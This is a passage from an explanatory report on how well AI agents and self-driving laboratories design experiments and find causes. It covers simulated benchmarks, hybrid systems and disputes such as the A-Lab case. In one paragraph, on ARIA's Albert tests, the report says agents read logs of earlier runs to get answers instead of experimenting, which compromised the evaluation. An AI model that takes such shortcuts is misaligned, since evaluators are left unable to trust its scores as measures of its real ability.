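| Selection | The records cover only some units, which distorts the correlations | 56% | 50% | 58% |
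| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting affects the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | One control raises the reported output but not the true output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much fail | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
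| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from a single run on a larger set of 540 worlds. Those for the GPT models come from 18 attempts per structure, so 6% is one success. No model scored above 6% on competing causes or hidden subtypes. When a problem had two causes, agents rarely recommended a fix for both. In three of the 60 hidden-subtype worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which subgroup to treat, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause.

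### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade any intervention an agent ran as if the agent had recommended it. Chen and colleagues used these grades to find out how far each investigation got. These percentages come from each model's first run, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| | Tested a true lever on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
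|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a control that mattered. When they failed, it was mostly because they had the wrong dose or had missed a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed at an earlier step. In four worlds out of ten, it never changed a control that mattered without also changing others, and an agent that changes three controls together cannot tell which one raised the output.

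Agents that ran a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the cause. A fix without a correct explanation may be enough in a greenhouse that never changes, but Richens and Everitt's theorem showed that adapting to changed conditions takes causal knowledge.

### Ranking by correlation, then testing

Chen and colleagues also wrote a short procedure that works without a language model. It measures the system once and ranks every setting by its correlation with the output. It then tests the top three settings in both directions and searches for the best dose of the one or two that helped most. The procedure fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. With so few worlds, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the larger set, the procedure fixed 52.8% of worlds and Claude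 Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

The benchmark is full of misleading correlations, but the procedure uses correlation only to decide what to test, so a false lead uses up two experiments and is then dropped. Testing in both directions also protects the procedure when a correlation has the wrong sign. Ranking the controls first saves many experiments. Testing all 25 in both directions would take 50, and the limit is 15, whereas testing the top three takes six and leaves nine for finding the dose.

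Choosing which controls to test matters a lot, since a procedure that set random controls to random doses fixed only 13% of the 54 worlds. Replacing the correlation ranking with a graph from a causal discovery algorithm did not help, and the best version fixed 46%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The procedure keeps all its data in memory, while the agents saw only the latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look up earlier data. The people who wrote the procedure also knew what kinds of world it would be tested on. The procedure explains the causes poorly, though, and it fixed none of the 120 worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes. An agent that could reason about two causes at once would have a clear advantage in those worlds, but so far the agents fail in them too.

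### When the question names the comparison

The same models do much better when someone tells them what to compare. In ACED's other set of tasks, an agent answers questions about systems of 10 to 30 variables, the simplest being whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these simplest questions correctly with at least one agent design, while models that answered without seeing any data got about half right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a failing system, scored between 96% and 100%.

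When a question names both variables, the agent has little planning left to do. It sets one variable, watches the other and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. An agent with a failing greenhouse must choose among 25 controls, 300 pairs of controls and 2,300 sets of three, each with many possible doses, and it can try only 15 combinations. The question-answering worlds also have no hidden variables, which makes their data easier to interpret, so naming the variables probably explains only part of the gap between the two sets of tasks.

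The software around a model can also affect its score. GPT-6 Astra answered 94% of the simple questions when it could write code from a single prompt, but only 62% when the software split planning, analysis and interpretation into separate stages. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% either way.

Harder tasks in this set ask for all the causes of a variable, or for an action that meets some condition. Claude Opus 5.5 did best among the agents with 94%, while an active learning algorithm that aimed its experiments at the question scored 96%. The hardest decisions required improving one outcome without harming a protected one. In one, an agent had to detect disorders earlier without adding to the burden of false positives. A wider screening panel raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left that burden almost unchanged, but the agent had to compare the options on both outcomes to know this. Across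 all 17 models, accuracy on such decisions was between 45% and 55%, depending on the agent design, compared with between 71% and 86% when the action only had to be good enough on one outcome.

Agents also sometimes failed after finding the right evidence. In runs without a limit on turns, 35% of failed attempts had already produced strong evidence for the correct answer.

### Memory and budget

Chen and colleagues repeated the repair tests with the whole conversation visible at every turn. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the rate for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, rose from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 found working fixes in 52% of worlds, up from 39%, though its explanations hardly improved. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no detectable improvement.

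With full memory, GPT-6 Astra fixed 65% of worlds. This figure is fairer to compare with the correlation procedure's 51%, because both then had access to everything they had seen. But it comes from one run on 54 worlds, and acceptance differed by as much as 20 points between identical runs of GPT-6.1 Sol, so a replication would be useful.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model tested with budgets other than 15 experiments. With 30 experiments, its acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30%. With eight, the share of worlds it fixed fell from 39% to 26%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Some of its failures with 15 experiments therefore probably happened because it ran out of experiments.

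### Drawing the whole graph

In the benchmark by Deb and colleagues, an agent must produce a complete causal graph instead of a repair. The graphs are small, with four to seven variables and five to nine arrows, but data are scarce. The agent gets 15 to 50 observations, and 10 to 25 samples from each intervention. It may run the smallest number of interventions that could determine every arrow, plus up to two more.

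The main score is *directed F1*, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the submitted arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the agent found. An arrow that points the wrong way counts as wrong. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the true graph has six arrows and an agent submits eight, three of them correct, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 3/6 and its F1 is 43%.

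| Method | Directed F1 without interventions | Directed F1 with interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random guessing | 23.6% | – |

PC is a standard algorithm that infers a graph from independence tests. Deb and colleagues added a greedy rule that intervenes on the variable with the most undirected links, then directs each link by checking whether the neighbour responds. Interventions tripled PC's score but made no difference to GPT-5.4's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with them. That drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that interventions helped either model infer better graphs.

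Random guessing scores so well because the graphs are dense. At the standard level, six of the ten pairs of variables are linked, so a random arrow has a 30% chance of being right. On sparser graphs, random guessing scored 16.9%.

PC and the language models also made different mistakes. About 67% of PC's arrows were correct, but it found only a third of the true ones. The language models submitted more arrows than their evidence supported, and only about 35% were correct. Deb and colleagues also counted one error for each link that was missing, extra, reversed or left without a direction. PC averaged 4.8 errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.3 and GPT-5.4 averaged 9.3. The true graphs have 6.8 arrows on average, so submitting an empty graph every time would have produced fewer errors than either model made.

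When the models could call functions for correlation and independence tests, they ran more tests and fewer interventions, and their scores fell to 28.0% and 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 outperformed the PC algorithm where data were scarcest, scoring 31.9% to PC's 15.2% on the hardest level, which had 15 observations of seven variables.

Each of the six levels has eight randomly generated worlds, or seeds, so every overall score is based on 48 worlds. Deb and colleagues consider this enough to show coarse trends but not fine rankings. The 11-point gap between PC and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two were equally good. Deb and colleagues tested only two models, both older than the leading ones in ACED, and used one style of prompt for each. They describe the results as an audit of the benchmark and plan sparser graphs and more seeds for the next version.

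### Whether agents learn from their results

An agent can choose sensible experiments and still ignore the results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested for this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, using agents that searched for influential genes and useful molecules. When the results were shuffled, so that each experiment returned the outcome of another, the agents performed just as well. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about genes and molecules and learned nothing useful from the feedback. Conventional methods that fit a statistical model to the results consistently did better than the agents.

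Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to newer ones. *FGSS-BO* (2026) includes a similar test of a system that combines a language model with a statistical model. The final result was slightly better with true feedback, and early progress was faster with shuffled feedback, but with six pairs of runs neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The statistical model always had the true results, so this was a milder test than Gupta's. ACED suggests that newer agents do respond to a clear success, since they nearly always recommended a fix they had seen work.

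*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents gain anything by choosing their own experiments. Its 22 simulated universes have unfamiliar physics, such as forces that periodically reverse or invisible matter that pulls on everything else. An agent places test particles, observes their paths, then submits a formula and a written explanation. It passes if the formula's predictions are within 10% of the true paths and a language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by experts.

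For comparison, Wiemann and colleagues also placed the particles at random and let the agents interpret what happened. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better when they chose their own experiments. The open-weight models did about as well with random placements as with their own.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds in a single attempt and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. The second figure overstates its ability as a scientist, because a researcher with five conflicting theories would not know which one is right, as the grader does.

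GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions. After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the numbers in it. The worlds that both models failed to work out mostly had hidden structure, such as extra dimensions or several kinds of particle. Agents failed mainly because they experimented too little. One agent missed a force that changes over time because it took measurements at too few different times.

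An analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, which Wiemann and colleagues cite, examined the written reasoning of agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a result refuted it in only 26%. They sometimes still reached the right answer, so scores based on final answers would not reveal these failures.

### Agents that read old logs

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports tests by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. The researchers built an agent called Albert, in which one copy of a language model proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks which hypothesis to test, and a third operates the simulated instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours to discover about five invented laws in each of five worlds.

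In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of experimenting. This was reasonable by the standards of the value of information, since the logs were relevant, took little effort to read, and were not ruled out by the task. But it spoiled the test, because the runs were supposed to be independent and a good score might only reflect what an earlier run had found. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard it as cheating. They concluded that test designers should expect agents to look for shortcuts, and they sealed off each run from the others.

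In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five laws.

The scoring was generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and kept the best run, so a model that found one law in two runs and four in the third would score four. They also did not subtract points for false laws, so a model that submitted three true laws and two false ones would score the same as one that submitted only the three true ones, even though a laboratory that relied on the false laws could waste months.

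Albert also had a practical task, which was to find the best mixture of 40 compounds. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. Letting the agents write code or keep notes on strategy between runs helped surprisingly little. Gemini 3.1 used code to run large searches, which produced the best materials on average but took about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of the large searches also exceeded the time or memory limits. These agents knew many optimisation methods but often picked one that did not suit the budget.

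### Letting an algorithm choose the experiment

Language models encode a lot of knowledge about which explanations are plausible, and algorithms are good at keeping track of evidence and comparing possible experiments. Several projects therefore divide the work between the two.

In Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, the loop runs as follows:

1. A small language model suggests many hypotheses, and a larger one selects a main hypothesis, some alternatives and the conditions worth exploring.
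2. An algorithm looks within those conditions for the experiment on which the hypotheses disagree most.
3. After the experiment, a fitting program adjusts each hypothesis to all the data so far.
4. The program refits the leading hypothesis to random resamples of the data and lowers its confidence if the answer keeps changing.
5. If confidence is high, the next experiment refines the leading hypothesis. Otherwise it again tries to separate the rivals.

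Suppose one hypothesis is that yield rises steadily with the dose of an additive, and another is that it stops rising at 5 kilograms per plot. Both predict the same harvest at 3 kilograms, so the algorithm would test a much higher dose.

Kabra and colleagues tried this on 45 simulated gene networks. The hybrid recovered the exact graph in 31.1% of them, compared with 6.7% for the best conventional method and none for the same language model working alone. The hybrid's performance fell substantially when they removed the step that looks for disagreement.

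The hybrid's advantage was smaller on simulated enzyme reactions, where it identified 35.1% of the rate laws and a Bayesian design method identified 31.6%. The Bayesian method was better on the easy tasks. The percentages for each difficulty level suggest that Kabra and colleagues scored the Bayesian method on only 38 of the 57 tasks, so the comparison may not be exact. The simulators had no noise. The main language model, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old, and a current model might do much better alone.

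A hybrid can also use a language model to help choose which variable to set. *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (2025) describes LeGIT, a system that adds a model's knowledge of the subject to numerical methods for picking targets. The paper reports that LeGIT did better than those methods on four benchmarks, and that it also did better than people. Gupta and colleagues proposed a simpler combination, in which the model's prior knowledge guides a rule that samples similar candidates. It matched or beat the other methods they tried, without requiring the model to learn from results during the search.

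All these hybrids depend on the quality of the model's suggestions. They cannot find an explanation that is missing from their hypotheses, just as a Bayesian program cannot find the true graph if its list omits it. A model's knowledge helps in a field that resembles its training data, but in a world like ACED's, where the roles of the controls are random, that knowledge could direct experiments to the wrong targets.

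### Simulated worlds and real science

With a simulator, researchers can grade experiments that nobody has run in the real world and compare models on identical problems. It also helps them tell whether a model learned an answer by experimenting or remembered it. Chen and colleagues replaced the names of variables with labels such as X₁ to check whether the names gave away answers. Without data, Claude Opus 5.5 got 45.3% of questions right with the real names and 44.4% with the labels.

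Because these benchmarks make prior knowledge useless, low scores on them do not prove that an agent would be unhelpful in a well-understood field. A grower whose plants are failing has good reasons to suspect some causes before others, and an agent that shares this knowledge would need fewer experiments in a real greenhouse than in ACED's. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds where such knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer.

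In other respects the simulations are easier than real research. ACED's agents receive a list of everything they can change and measure. Each control takes exactly the value they choose, 400 fresh units are always ready, and the instruments make no errors. Real experimenters may have to invent an instrument, notice that a pump has failed or wait a season for the result. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in these simulations as evidence that a system is ready for real scientific or policy work.

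The repair tests also don't measure whether an agent would experiment safely. Three of the greenhouse's controls reduce the yield above a certain dose, but pushing one too far only uses up one of the agent's 15 experiments, and the next 400 plants arrive healthy. In the final answer, a harmful fix scores zero, the same as no fix, so an unsure agent can guess without risking its score, even though a wrong guess could destroy a real grower's crop.

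## What automated laboratories have done

Physical laboratories lack the exact controls and error-free instruments of ACED's simulated greenhouses. Pipettes can deliver the wrong amount, powders can react only in part, and an instrument can fail to distinguish the intended product from a well-known one. Software predictions are not reliable enough to replace measurements. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) reports that when software ranks new proteins designed to bind to a target, 60% to more than 80% of the highest-ranked typically fail in laboratory tests.

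In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine the next choice. When such a laboratory "discovers" something, it may have carried out a protocol, optimised an outcome or established a cause, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### Executing, optimising and establishing causes

A laboratory executes a protocol if its robots follow the instructions, such as spreading 5 kilograms of additive on each of 20 plots. It optimises an outcome if it finds a recipe that gives a better result than earlier ones. It establishes a cause if it shows that changing one thing changes another, in a comparison where nothing else can explain the difference.

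Suppose a program starts with no additive and little water, which gives a yield of 50, and ends with additive and plenty of water, which gives 80. It set both variables itself, so if the weather stayed the same, the new recipe works better. But the extra water alone may have caused the whole increase. Plots with plenty of water and no additive would show whether it did, though a program built only to maximize yield may never try them, because its results so far give no reason to expect more than 80 there.

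### Adam and Eve

In 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues built the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). King's team later built Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied what the genes of brewer's yeast do. Adam stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

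Suppose either of two genes could produce an enzyme the yeast needs to make a nutrient. If a strain without the first gene grows only when the nutrient is in its food, while a strain without the second grows normally, the first gene is the better candidate. Algorithms for active causal discovery run the same loop in simulation. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself in this way, though Adam is his own project.

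Adam's successor, Eve, worked on early-stage drug discovery, screening compounds and using the results to decide which to test next. A drug screen can succeed without anyone knowing why the winning compound works. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, which mostly search for better outcomes, and Adam as the ancestor of systems that test explanations.

### A closed loop with yeast

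A more recent system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden continues the research behind Adam, with King as the senior researcher. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes the loop in enough detail to follow each step.

| Step | Software | Robots and instruments | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather knowledge | | | Assembled about 60,000 structured facts about yeast |
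| Form hypotheses | Found 735 logic programs that fit the facts | | Combined these with chemical measurements to get 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids |
| Choose what to test | Checked the database for earlier results | | Selected hypotheses about five amino acids |
| Design the experiment | A language model planned the interventions and wrote the machine instructions | | Set the scope and safety limits |
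| Run it | Directed the equipment | Moved liquids, grew cells, took samples | Carried plates between workstations, restocked supplies |
| Measure | | Tracked growth, then analysed the cells' chemistry by mass spectrometry | |
| Update | Stored the results and ranked new candidate explanations | | Fed new data back into the software |

The hypotheses came from *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches a body of facts for explicit rules. For example, one rule might be that if a chemical stress lowers the amount of some substance in the cell, adding that substance may protect the cell. Unlike the inner workings of a neural network, such a rule can be inspected before anyone spends a week testing it. The language model was used only afterwards, to plan the tests.

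The five amino acids were glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine. The experiments tested whether adding them to yeast interacted with various kinds of chemical stress. Each test needs four sets of cultures: one with neither treatment, one with each treatment alone and one with both. The single-treatment cultures are needed to calculate how much growth to expect if the two treatments act independently. Suppose caffeine alone cuts growth to 60% of normal and arginine alone cuts it to 90%. If they acted independently, the two together would give about 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Growth of 40% would mean that each makes the other more harmful.

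In the tests, arginine and caffeine together did inhibit growth more than their separate effects predicted. The system had also predicted that arginine would protect cells from lithium, but it did not. Glutamate made cells more sensitive to spermine, but it did not build up inside them as hypothesized. The glutamate experiment therefore supports a causal effect of the supplement on growth, but not the proposed mechanism.

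The system had predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the data did not support the predicted mechanism. The researchers then used the new chemical measurements in a regression model to rank other compounds that might explain resistance. The model identified aminoadipate, an intermediate in lysine metabolism, as a candidate, but this was only a correlation. The most interesting result came from the next experiment, in which the researchers added aminoadipate to yeast exposed to formic acid. Growth improved by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre. The team describes this as the first demonstration that aminoadipate can confer such resistance.

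This is a causal result, because the laboratory set the amount of aminoadipate instead of waiting for it to vary. As in ACED's simple procedure, correlation had only suggested what to test. The result does not establish that yeast normally protects itself with aminoadipate, because a substance can help when an experimenter adds it and still play no part in the cell's own defences.

The machine's share of the credit is harder to determine. The Brighter Side of News writes that the machine encountered contradictory evidence and formed a new explanation, but the same article reports that people chose which hypotheses to test and fed the data back in.

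The database made at least one experiment unnecessary. The software proposed that proline would protect against formic acid, then found that an earlier run had used proline as a control and that those measurements contradicted the idea. Repeating positive results becomes more important as the laboratory tests more hypotheses. If all 1,933 hypotheses were false and the laboratory tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 97 would still appear to be true.

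### A brighter material in twelve hours

PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, searched for ways to make lead-free light-emitting crystals brighter. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. Scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve. The platform then varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time, running the reactions in small flowing droplets. It measured the light from each product and used the result to choose the next recipe.

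PoLARIS optimised an outcome, the brightness of the crystals, and brightness improved. People can use the recipe without knowing which change was responsible, but anyone who wants to make the crystals in a different reactor will probably need to know.

Experiments run by an optimiser still need controls. If the lamp that illuminates the samples became 10% stronger as it warmed up during a run, later recipes would look better than earlier ones without being better. Repeating the first recipe at the end would reveal the drift and would use one experiment in 120.

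### From written instructions to robot movements

Optimisation and causal claims both depend on the robots having carried out the recorded steps. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, addresses only this requirement. Its language-model agents turn a chemist's goal into instructions for a robotic workstation called Big Kahuna. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the developers compared 20 configurations of the agents, ten times each, on five experiments. These ranged from a simple calibration sample to a timed synthesis across several plates.

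In the final version, the workstation always accepted the instructions for four of the five experiments and occasionally had problems with the fifth. But the robot fully carried out only two of the five. A machine can accept instructions that it cannot complete or that would make the wrong mixture.

AutoLabs checks its own protocols before a person reviews them. Its language model got the procedure right more often when it worked through a checklist. Without one, it caught more mistakes in chemical amounts but sometimes included needless steps, such as adding extra water. This work took place in one laboratory with one instrument.

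Delley and colleagues at Google built VERID, a system that maintains a *digital twin* of the laboratory equipment, a running record of every plate, pipette tip and volume of liquid. Before the robot moves, VERID tries each set of commands on a copy of that record and rejects impossible ones, such as drawing liquid from an empty well. The agents that used VERID ran on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All the experiments used food dye and water.

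In one test, an agent had to dilute four dyes in a series of steps, each of which should halve the concentration. The plate reader, which measures how much light a sample absorbs, showed that each step reduced the concentration of three of the dyes by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Such errors compound over a series. After ten steps a dye should be at 1/1,024 of its original strength, but with a factor of 1.45 it would be at about 1/41, or 25 times too strong. A biologist who used those wells to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic would get a badly wrong answer.

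The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then found the causes by watching video of the wells. The robot was dispensing and drawing liquid at the bottom, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried forward 68% to 70% of the dye instead of half. Some tips were also pressing against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. The agent rewrote the protocol to keep the tips 1.5 millimetres above the floor and to mix from bottom to top, and the average dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. VERID's simulation had not prevented the error, because it tracks volumes and positions but not how dye settles.

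### The channel that was not broken

A second test with VERID shows what a control can do. The robot has eight pipetting channels side by side, and the agent planned to mix dye in a trough with all of them. The simulation rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent instead mixed with channels 1 to 7, keeping channel 8 out of the trough, and then used all eight to move dye into a plate for measurement.

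For every dye, the samples from channel 8 absorbed 28% to 47% less light than they should have. The obvious explanation was that the channel delivered too little liquid. Repeating the run would have strengthened that conclusion, because samples from channel 8 would have absorbed too little light each time.

But channel 8 differed from the others in two ways. It was a different piece of hardware, and its tip was the only one that had not been used for mixing. The agent designed tests, spread over two runs, to separate these explanations. The table gives the absorbance of the green dye, where a higher number means more dye.

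| Test | Tips that had mixed dye | Tip or tips that had stayed dry |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tips dry | – | 1.58 on average |
| Channels 1–7 mix, channel 8 stays dry | about 2.25 | 1.63 (channel 8) |
| Channels 2–8 mix, channel 1 stays dry | 2.20 (channel 8) | 1.58 (channel 1) |

When channel 1 stayed dry, it gave the low reading and channel 8 gave a high one, so the low reading followed the dry tip, whichever channel held it. In the first row, all eight channels had dry tips and agreed, so the dry-tip readings are the ones to trust. Channel 8 had therefore been working properly, and the other seven had delivered too much because mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside their tips that later washed into the samples.

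The film added about 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer, or 41%, but the same volume adds only 20% to a 24-microlitre transfer. This difference also explains a second anomaly in the original data, a disagreement of about 15% between samples at the two dilution levels.

The original run confounded the effect of the channel with that of the mixing. The agent removed the confounding by choosing which tip stayed dry, so its finding about the equipment's plumbing was a causal discovery, though a small one. A person decided which of the protocol's limitations to accept and which to tackle, and the agent did the diagnosis alone.

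The same fault could easily produce a false success. If a drug screen always put its untreated samples in channel 8 and its treated ones in the other seven, the film alone would make the treated samples read about 40% higher. This difference would appear in every repetition. Rotating the untreated samples among the channels would reveal the fault, as would running a plate of only untreated samples.

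Nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, unlike a business rival or a military opponent, and King argues that this is partly why science suits AI. But channel 8 was still misleading, even without anyone intending it to be.

### When more experiments made the answer worse

In VERID's last test, agents worked without supervision. A program prepared four mixtures of two dyes each, and an agent had one plate, a limited number of tips and an overhead camera to work out what was in them. A plate reader that the agent could not consult then measured the true composition. The agent's score, in millinats, reflects how far its proportions were from the true ones, with an added penalty for a wrong total concentration, so a perfect score is zero.

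Some agents had to plan all their experiments at once, while others saw results between rounds.

| Challenge | All experiments planned at once | Results seen between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without notes | 205 | 85 |
| 2A, without notes | 142 | 307 |
| 2B, with notes from 2A | 162 | 58 |

Feedback helped the agent in the first challenge but made its results worse in Challenge 2A. There the agent added small amounts of concentrated dye to the unknown mixtures, which overwhelmed the camera's red channel, and the small transfers were inaccurate. The agent's error rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds because it interpreted the new data with a wrong model of the instrument.

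The agent worked out from inconsistencies in its data that the camera was saturating, and it wrote down limits for its successor. In Challenge 2B, the agent that inherited these notes used a series of dilutions instead and finished at 58. Delley and colleagues present this as a more than five-fold improvement due to learning across runs. That may be right, but each cell of the table has only one run and no agent faced Challenge 2B without notes, so the improvement could also be due to luck or easier mixtures. The agent that planned everything at once also inherited notes, but it did slightly worse than its predecessor.

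### The A-Lab dispute

None of these controls help if the instrument gives the same reading for two different outcomes. That problem is central to the best-known dispute about a self-driving laboratory. In November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab had worked by itself for 17 days and made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted (Chemistry World, 2024).

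A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. The scattered beams form a pattern of peaks whose angles and strengths depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software then adjusts a model of the crystal until the pattern calculated from the model fits the measured one, a method called *Rietveld refinement*. If the result indicates that the target material has not formed, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again.

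Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They began with the A-Lab team's classification of the 58 attempts, which lists 36 successes (two of which needed human help), seven partial successes (in which the target made up less than half of the product) and 15 failures. The 41 in the headline was therefore 34 unaided successes plus the seven partial ones. Solid-state chemists normally try to make a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material, so even the 50% threshold for a full success was unusual.

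Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 successes.

| Error | Successes affected |
|---|---|
| The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered material, with no evidence of order | 24 |
| The model fitted the measured pattern too poorly to mean anything | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| The material was already in the standard database | 3 |

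In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random. A-Lab chose its targets from a computed database that contains no disordered compounds. It could therefore predict an ordered "new" material whose disordered form chemists had known for decades.

One of the targets was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. Its predicted ordered structure should produce an extra peak at about 21°, and the measured pattern has none. The spacing of the atoms also has an ordinary explanation. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely, and the repeat distance of a mixed crystal changes roughly in proportion to its composition. That distance is 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 for pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's own file, so the share of nickel is about

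(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

or one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, just as in the recipe. The robots had apparently made a mixture that chemists had studied for many years.

Another target, an oxide of lead, antimony and tin, has ordered and disordered forms with almost identical X-ray patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. The two forms are like causal graphs in the same Markov equivalence class, in that repeating the same measurement cannot separate them and only a different kind of measurement could.

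After Robert Palgrave of University College London, one of the critics, raised his first objections online, Ceder replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that A-Lab had made compounds with the right ingredients.

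That evidence does not resolve the main objection, because the ordered and disordered forms of Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same elements in the same proportions. Ceder's point about the aim is fairer, since A-Lab did select recipes, run them and act on the results without people for more than two weeks, and the critics called many aspects of the work impressive. But the paper's central claim was about new materials. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not part of either team, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that a knowledgeable person has to determine what the laboratory made until AI can handle crystals in which different elements share positions.

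In their reanalysis, Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the X-ray data from published images, which made the data less precise, and they do not present their fits as definitive. But for many of the compounds, they needed to show only that a known material fit the pattern at least as well as A-Lab's target. A-Lab's software had looked for evidence that its target was present without properly testing the known alternatives.

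Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the *Nature* paper has since received a correction because outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

The underlying problem extends beyond A-Lab. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) argues that prediction tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. He discusses TaCr₂O₆, which Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted as a new compound but which turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

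### Instruments, people and replication

A self-driving laboratory can test only causes that its robots can change and whose effects its instruments can detect. The Chalmers system can add a chemical to yeast and measure growth, but its hypotheses so far concern fairly simple chemical interactions. PoLARIS can vary a recipe within limits that scientists set. Neither system can work out that the answer probably lies in an experiment it lacks the equipment for and then build that equipment, as a human researcher might.

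Laboratories described as "autonomous" also depend on a good deal of human work. Sisson describes A-Lab in 2026 as running through the night without staff, but the robots cannot always recover if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. The laboratory now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people maintain the machines and set the direction of the research.

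That speed is useful only if the analysis is reliable. A laboratory that works 100 times as fast and misidentifies the same share of its products will publish 100 times as many mistakes. King, who expects AI to make science more reproducible, lists the automation of error among AI's dangers.

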